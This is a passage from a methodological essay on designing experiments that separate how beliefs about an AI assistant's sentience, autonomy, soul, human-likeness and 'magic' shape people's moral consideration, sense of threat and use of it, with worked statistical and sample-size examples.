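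Lee and colleagues found no sign that analytical thinkers or people familiar with the sources were more sceptical of the AI predictions. If knowledge made AI seem less magical, and seeming magical made its predictions more believable, people familiar with AI should have been more sceptical. However, participants rated their own familiarity, and someone can feel familiar with AI without knowing how it works.

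## How an experiment could separate the causes

People who think an AI has feelings may also think that it has a soul or that what it does is magical, so surveys alone can't show which of these beliefs changes their reactions. Experiments can separate the beliefs better by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of an AI. The main obstacle is that readers fill in whatever a description leaves out, so a sentence written to change one belief often changes several.

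### What readers fill in

*Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) studies this problem in political science. Two versions of a description are information equivalent if their readers differ only in their beliefs about the attribute the researcher wants to vary. Otherwise, a difference in reactions could come from any of the beliefs that the description changed.

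In Dafoe and colleagues' main experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and said whether they would support using military force against it. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers also asked about ten background characteristics, such as the country's wealth, religion and trade with the United States. They call these questions placebo tests, because the answers should not depend on which version people read. In the simplest version of the experiment, all ten answers differed between the two groups. People who read about a democracy were more likely to picture a rich, mostly white and Christian country allied with the United States. If they were reluctant to attack it, any of those beliefs could have been the reason.

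These readers' assumption was reasonable, since democracies are richer on average. Dafoe and colleagues argue that people fill gaps in a description with whatever usually accompanies the details they are given. Readers told that an AI has feelings will therefore usually assume that it also has a will.

The experiment also compared three remedies. Telling readers that the situation was general, and not about a particular country, made no difference. Stating some of the other characteristics helped with those characteristics and closely related ones, but not with the rest. The best remedy was a story in which luck decided whether the country stayed a democracy. An officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the army takes over, and in the other he survives and the democracy continues. Since only the bullet's path differs, readers can infer little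 about the country's wealth or religion from the outcome.

A similar story could work for an AI's autonomy. It could describe a company that builds twenty identical assistants and draws lots to decide which ones may set their own goals. Readers would then have no reason to think that the chosen assistants were more advanced or better made. The method would work less well for sentience, because no company knows how to give an assistant feelings. The method also wouldn't help with readers who think that anything that feels must have a will.

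For those readers, researchers have to say outright whether the assistant has a will. Pauketat and colleagues did this in their later Corion experiments, and most of the spillover between autonomy and sentience disappeared. But each added detail makes a description more tiring to read and may make it less believable. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a Western European democracy that uses sharia law in criminal cases, which doesn't exist. An assistant that suffers but wants nothing may seem just as strange. Added details can also strengthen other unwanted associations. For example, if the nuclear scenario took place in the Middle East, readers would connect democracy with religion even more strongly.

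The most practical approach is to state the other attributes, vary them independently (called crossing), and ask every participant about every belief. The questions are necessary because stating and crossing the attributes never work perfectly. Only 14 percent of the scenario experiments that Dafoe and colleagues reviewed showed any awareness of the problem.

### Why adjusting for a trait doesn't separate causes

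Researchers often try to rule out an explanation by adjusting for a trait, such as participants' general tendency to anthropomorphise. In a randomised experiment, this rules out less than it seems to, because random assignment already makes the groups about equally prone to anthropomorphise. The trait can explain a difference between the groups only if they differ on it by chance.

Adjusting for covariates, which are variables recorded before randomisation, mainly makes the estimate more precise. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, recommends it for that purpose in *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products*. Adjusting for a covariate that has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome reduces the number of participants needed by about 16 percent (0.4 squared).

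Adjustment can't show what the description made people think. Someone with no interest in spirits might read about Corion's pleasure in the breeze and decide that this assistant has a soul, while still scoring low on techno-animism. Researchers have to ask people whether they think Corion has a soul, or give them different reasons to believe that it does and see whether their reactions change.

Adjusting for whether readers believe an assistant has a soul can make the estimate of how a sentience description affects them less accurate. Suppose 400 readers take part, half of them warm towards machines and half cool. Half of each group read that the assistant is sentient, and the rest read that it isn't. The sentience description raises everyone's moral consideration for the assistant by 0.5 points. Belief in a soul has no effect on moral consideration, but the description makes that belief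 more common. Among warm readers, 80 of the 100 told that the assistant is sentient believe it has a soul, compared with 40 of the 100 told that it isn't. Among cool readers, the numbers are 40 and 0.

| Average moral consideration | Believe it has a soul | Don't believe it has a soul | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read that it isn't sentient | 5.00 (40 warm) | 3.75 (60 warm, 100 cool) | 4.00 |
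| Read that it is sentient | 4.83 (80 warm, 40 cool) | 4.00 (20 warm, 60 cool) | 4.50 |
| Apparent effect | −0.17 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Only the last column is correct. Among believers, sentience seems to reduce moral consideration because the description added 40 readers to that group who already cared less about machines. The researcher has therefore compared different kinds of people, which random assignment was meant to prevent.

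Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) call this post-treatment bias in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. They found practices that risk it in 35 of 75 articles with experiments in three leading political science journals. Nine of the articles adjusted for a variable that the treatment had changed, according to the articles' own evidence.

Excluding people who fail a manipulation check carries the same risk, since the people who believe one description may differ from those who believe another. Researchers who exclude people can at least report the results with and without them, as Momen and colleagues did in their android experiment.

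### Moderators and mediators

A trait is a moderator if it makes people react more or less strongly to a description. A belief is a mediator if the description changes it and that change then affects the reaction. For example, a tendency to see minds in trees might moderate reactions to Corion, while the belief that Corion has a soul might mediate them.

Moderators are awkward to measure. If researchers ask about them after people read the description, it may influence the answers, but asking beforehand may change how people read it. Someone who has just rated how conscious robots are will probably pay more attention to Corion's moods. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, show that with either order, researchers can't tell even whether a trait strengthens or weakens an effect unless they make further assumptions.

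They illustrate the problem with an experiment in Kenya on whether campaign speeches about land appeal more to people who feel insecure about their own land. The experimenters asked a random half of participants about land before the speech and the rest after it. In both halves, the speech seemed to work better on insecure people, but the result was statistically significant only when the halves were combined. Blackwell and colleagues show how comparing the two orders can narrow the range of possible answers.

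It may be simpler to measure the trait in a separate survey a few weeks earlier. Blackwell and colleagues cite a comparison by Sheagley and Clifford, who got similar results whether they measured moderators in an earlier survey or just before the treatment. This suggests that asking just before the treatment doesn't distort the results much, at least for the political topics they studied.

Mediators are even harder to separate, because researchers usually randomise the description and only measure the belief, as in the path analyses of the Corion data. Dafoe and colleagues warn that statistical mediation analysis typically needs assumptions that are at least as strong as those of their own method and harder to check.

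A better test is to manipulate the mediator. If a feeling assistant seems threatening only because readers infer that it has a will, it should stop seeming threatening when they read that it has none. Experiments 3 and 4 on Corion allowed roughly this test for autonomy. An experiment could test the role of souls in the same way by telling all readers whether the assistant can feel and giving only some of them a reason to believe it has a soul.

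### Eleven features at once

The conjoint experiment by Ladak and colleagues shows how many features can be randomised together. They chose the 11 features from earlier research and from a pretest in which people rated 24 candidates. Each of the 1,163 participants made 13 choices between two descriptions, always with the same seven of the 11 features, which gave 30,238 descriptions in all.

The estimates below show how much more often participants picked a being as the more wrong to harm when it had a given feature. They are in percentage points and compare having the feature "to a great extent" with having it "not at all", unless the table gives another comparison.

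| Feature | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Human-like body, compared with no body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Autonomy | 10.6 |
| Complex program | 9.1 |
| Intelligence, compared with "somewhat" | 8.4 |
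| Social companionship as its purpose, compared with three others | 8.2 to 11.5 |

Because the experiment assigned features at random, autonomous beings were on average no more emotional or cooperative than other beings, so the 10.6 points for autonomy can't come from other features in the descriptions. The experiment also nearly isolates the effect of appearance. A robot-like body added 6.6 points compared with no body, and a human-like body added 9.3 more than a robot-like one.

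It is less clear what participants imagined. Each participant saw no information about four of the features and could make assumptions about them. Ladak and colleagues also didn't ask whether participants thought a particular being could feel, so expressing emotions might have raised moral consideration because people inferred feeling, or because the being seemed friendlier or more human. When the researchers asked 20 new people to explain their choices, almost half indicated that they had chosen beings whose features made them seem more human. Several features other than human-likeness may therefore affect moral consideration partly by making a being seem more human.

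The choices also show only which of two beings people would rather not harm, since even someone who thinks harming either would be fine has to pick one. Ladak and colleagues suggest that cooperation and moral judgement matter because people see AI as threatening, and so care only about AIs that mean well. This is reasonable, but they didn't measure how threatening people found AI, so the experiment can't test it. They also note that "to a great extent" may be a bigger step for some features than for others, which makes the ranking less certain than it looks in the table.

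### A proposed experiment

This proposed experiment would randomise several attributes at once, as the conjoint experiment did, but each participant would read about only one assistant and answer questions about what they believe it is. The assistant handles bookings at a small hotel. Its description has five parts, each with two versions.

| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
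| Autonomy | It sets its own goals each day and can turn down a task | It does only the tasks that staff give it |
| Sentience | Some things feel pleasant to it and others unpleasant | Nothing feels pleasant or unpleasant to it |
| Human-like presentation | It is called Maya and speaks in a warm voice | It is called Unit 12 and prints plain text |
| Soul cue | On its first day, a priest blesses it in a ceremony | On its first day, the manager presents it at a product launch |
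| Magic cue | Nobody at the hotel can explain how it works | A short passage explains how it works |

Crossing all five gives 32 versions. Participants would rate how wrong it would be to delete the assistant without a good reason, how threatening it is, and how willing they would be to use it for their own bookings and for advice about their trip.

Participants would also rate how far this assistant governs itself, feels, seems human, has a soul or spirit, and seems magical. They would say whether it is the same individual from month to month, which covers personhood in the everyday sense without repeating the moral question in other words. Half would answer these belief questions before rating their reactions and half afterwards, in case the questions suggest ideas that participants didn't already have. A survey several weeks earlier would measure AI literacy, techno-animism and the tendency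 to anthropomorphise, using an anthropomorphism scale without its items about machines.

Each row of the next table shows what we would expect if only one explanation were true, though several could be true together. The predictions about AI use are the least certain because earlier studies measured very different kinds of use.

| Explanation | Moral consideration | Threat | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
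| Perceived sentience | Higher for a feeling assistant, even one called Unit 12 | No change, since its autonomy is stated | Lower for advice |
| Perceived autonomy | A little higher for a self-governing assistant | Higher | Lower where mistakes are costly |
| Overall human-likeness | Higher for Maya, and for any version that seems more human | Higher, if it seems to make humans less special | Higher |
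| Belief in its soul | Higher after the blessing, even if it feels nothing | Little change | Little change |
| Perceived magic | Little change | Little change | Higher when nobody can explain it, mostly among people who know little about AI |
| General tendency to anthropomorphise | Cues have different effects on people with strong and weak tendencies | The same | The same |

The unusual versions separate the explanations best. If people are more considerate towards a blessed assistant that feels nothing, and say that it has a soul but no feelings, then belief in a soul probably affects how they treat it, independently of belief in feelings. If they are equally considerate towards Unit 12 and Maya when both can feel, the effect of sentience probably doesn't depend on resemblance to a human.

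All five cues would still affect more than the factor each is meant to change. A blessing shows that people at the hotel value the assistant, so readers may be considerate out of respect for those people. People also bless boats and cars without thinking they have souls, so a blessing may barely change whether readers believe the assistant has one. A product launch suggests that the assistant is mass-produced and easy to replace. Giving both events the same guests and the same speech of thanks would help.

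It is even harder to explain how the assistant works without changing other beliefs. If the explanation says that the assistant predicts likely words, readers may doubt that it feels or decides anything, and they may also trust the hotel more for being open about its technology. The other cues have side effects too. Maya's voice suggests moods, a self-governing assistant is less predictable, and an assistant with feelings seems to have a will. The belief questions can't prevent these side effects, but they would show how much each cue had changed beliefs it wasn't meant to change.

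### Allowing for the leaks

If the leaks are moderate, researchers can allow for them with simultaneous equations. Here is an invented example with two cues. The sentience sentence raises perceived sentience by 2 points, perceived autonomy by 0.4 and moral consideration by 0.30. The autonomy sentence raises perceived autonomy by 2 points, perceived sentience by 0.2 and moral consideration by 0.20. If *s* is the effect of one point of perceived sentience on moral consideration, and *a* is the effect of one point of perceived autonomy, then:

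2*s* + 0.4*a* = 0.30

0.2*s* + 2*a* = 0.20

The solution is *s* = 0.13 and *a* = 0.09, so perceived sentience matters about one and a half times as much as perceived autonomy. The same calculation for moral treatment in the fourth Corion experiment gives roughly 0.10 for sentience and 0.09 for autonomy per standard deviation.

This works only if the sentences affect moral consideration solely through the measured beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues show that experiments on beliefs depend on such an assumption, called an exclusion restriction. It would fail if the sentences also worked through respect for the hotel's staff, unless researchers measured that respect too. The equations also assume that the effects add up. For Corion they didn't quite, because having both capacities added little to having one. If a cue hardly changes the belief it is meant to change, as might happen with the blessing,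 the estimates will be very unreliable.

### How many people it would take

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (80 percent power) and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. To meet both standards, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate, which is the typical size of the error from sampling. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5 percent risk, and 0.84, for the 80 percent chance.

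If *N* people are split equally between two versions, the standard error of the difference is 2/√*N* in units of Cohen's *d*. For an effect of 0.25, about the size of the Corion effects on moral consideration:

0.25 = 2.8 × 2/√*N*, so √*N* = 22.4 and *N* is about 500.

Finding out whether a second cue changes that effect takes far more people. Suppose sentience raises moral consideration by 0.25 when the assistant is called Maya, but only by half as much, 0.125, when it is called Unit 12. The researcher now has to detect the difference between the two effects, which is also 0.125. It depends on four group averages instead of two, each from only a quarter of the participants, so its standard error is 4/√*N*:

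0.125 = 2.8 × 4/√*N*, so √*N* = 89.6 and *N* is about 8,000.

The number is 16 times as large because the difference is half the size and its standard error is twice the size. Each of these changes multiplies the sample by four. Stronger interactions need fewer people:

| What the second cue does to an effect of 0.25 | Difference to detect | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses it (to −0.25) | 0.50 | About 500 |
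| Removes it (to 0) | 0.25 | About 2,000 |
| Halves it (to 0.125) | 0.125 | About 8,000 |

Pauketat and colleagues doubled their sample for Experiment 4 partly because Experiment 3 had too little power to detect interactions. By the same formula, the 741 people in Experiment 3 were enough to detect a difference of about 0.41, and the 1,451 in Experiment 4 were enough to detect one of about 0.29. If one capacity halved the effect of the other, an experiment of either size could easily fail to detect it.

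With 8,000 people, the proposed experiment would have about 250 readers for each of its 32 versions. That is enough because the estimate of each cue's average effect comes from comparing the 4,000 people who read one form of the cue with the 4,000 who read the other. At the rate Ladak and colleagues paid, $1.45 per participant for a survey of about nine minutes, 8,000 people would cost a manageable $11,600 before the recruitment website's fees and the earlier survey. If a trait measured in the earlier survey correlates at 0.4 with the outcome, adjusting for it would reduce the number of people needed to about 6,700.

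A larger risk is testing too many interactions. Five cues form ten pairs, so with three reactions there are 30 possible interactions. Even if none were real, we would still expect one or two to look significant at the 5 percent level. Researchers should choose the few that matter most before they collect any data, such as whether presentation changes the effect of sentience.

### From imagined assistants to live ones

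A participant in a vignette experiment has to read about the blessing, but a hotel guest may never hear of it. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared three survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same topics. In the survey experiments, information changed what people knew and thought. The two real announcements had a detectable effect only among people who were exposed to them. A vignette can therefore show how people react when they learn that an assistant has feelings, but it will exaggerate the effect on a public that mostly isn't paying attention.

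Participants may guess what the researchers want and answer accordingly. Mummolo and Peterson tested this in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* by telling randomly chosen participants what the experimenters intended. This didn't alter the results across five experimental designs and more than 12,000 participants. The designs came from political science, where people may hold firmer views than they do about Corion, but the finding makes it less likely that participants would generally answer to please the researchers.

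A gap between words and behaviour is more worrying. Ladak and colleagues point to the privacy paradox, in which people say they value privacy but do little online to protect it. Someone who says it would be wrong to delete Maya might not give up five minutes to prevent it.

Researchers can study behaviour by letting people use a real system and changing only its label. Metzgar cites studies by Yin and Hohenstein and their colleagues in which AI-written replies made people feel more heard and AI explanations were rated more highly, but both advantages shrank when people knew the text came from an AI. The words were no worse, so the label must have reduced the advantages.

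A "human" label can't separate these causes because it implies a body, a childhood, feelings, a will and, to many people, a soul all at once. An experiment could use narrower descriptions. Everyone would use the same booking assistant after reading one of four short introductions, which vary whether it sets its own goals and whether it can feel. Banks and Li used similar introductions for their companion Jackie, but changed thought and emotion together.

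Even when the system is identical, the conversations can differ. Metzgar's participants spoke more words to partners they believed were human, which gave the AI more to respond to. The conversations they rated as better may therefore have been somewhat better. Researchers could give every participant the same prewritten replies, though this would make the conversation stiffer, or they could ask people who don't know the labels to rate the transcripts. If those people also prefer the "human" conversations, the label has changed the conversation as well as the participants' opinion of it.

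Metzgar also used a control that researchers could adapt for people. In simulated conversations between language models, she told some models that their partner was "a human" or "an AI", and 17 of 23 measures of the conversations differed. She gave other models the same words as meaningless code words, and none of the measures differed. In a study of people, researchers could call the assistant's project "Feeling" in one group and "Filing" in another, without making any claim about what the assistant can do. If the name alone made people kinder, belief couldn't explain the whole effect of a label saying that the assistant feels.

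A live assistant may also contradict its introduction. If a guest who has read that the assistant has feelings asks how its day was, it might reply that it is a program without feelings. Researchers would have to have it give the same noncommittal answer to such questions in every group. They could then tell each participant that the hotel is about to delete the assistant's memory, and offer to keep it if the participant spends five minutes on a dull form. Afterwards, they would have to tell participants that the introductions were invented, since nobody can currently certify that a booking assistant has feelings.
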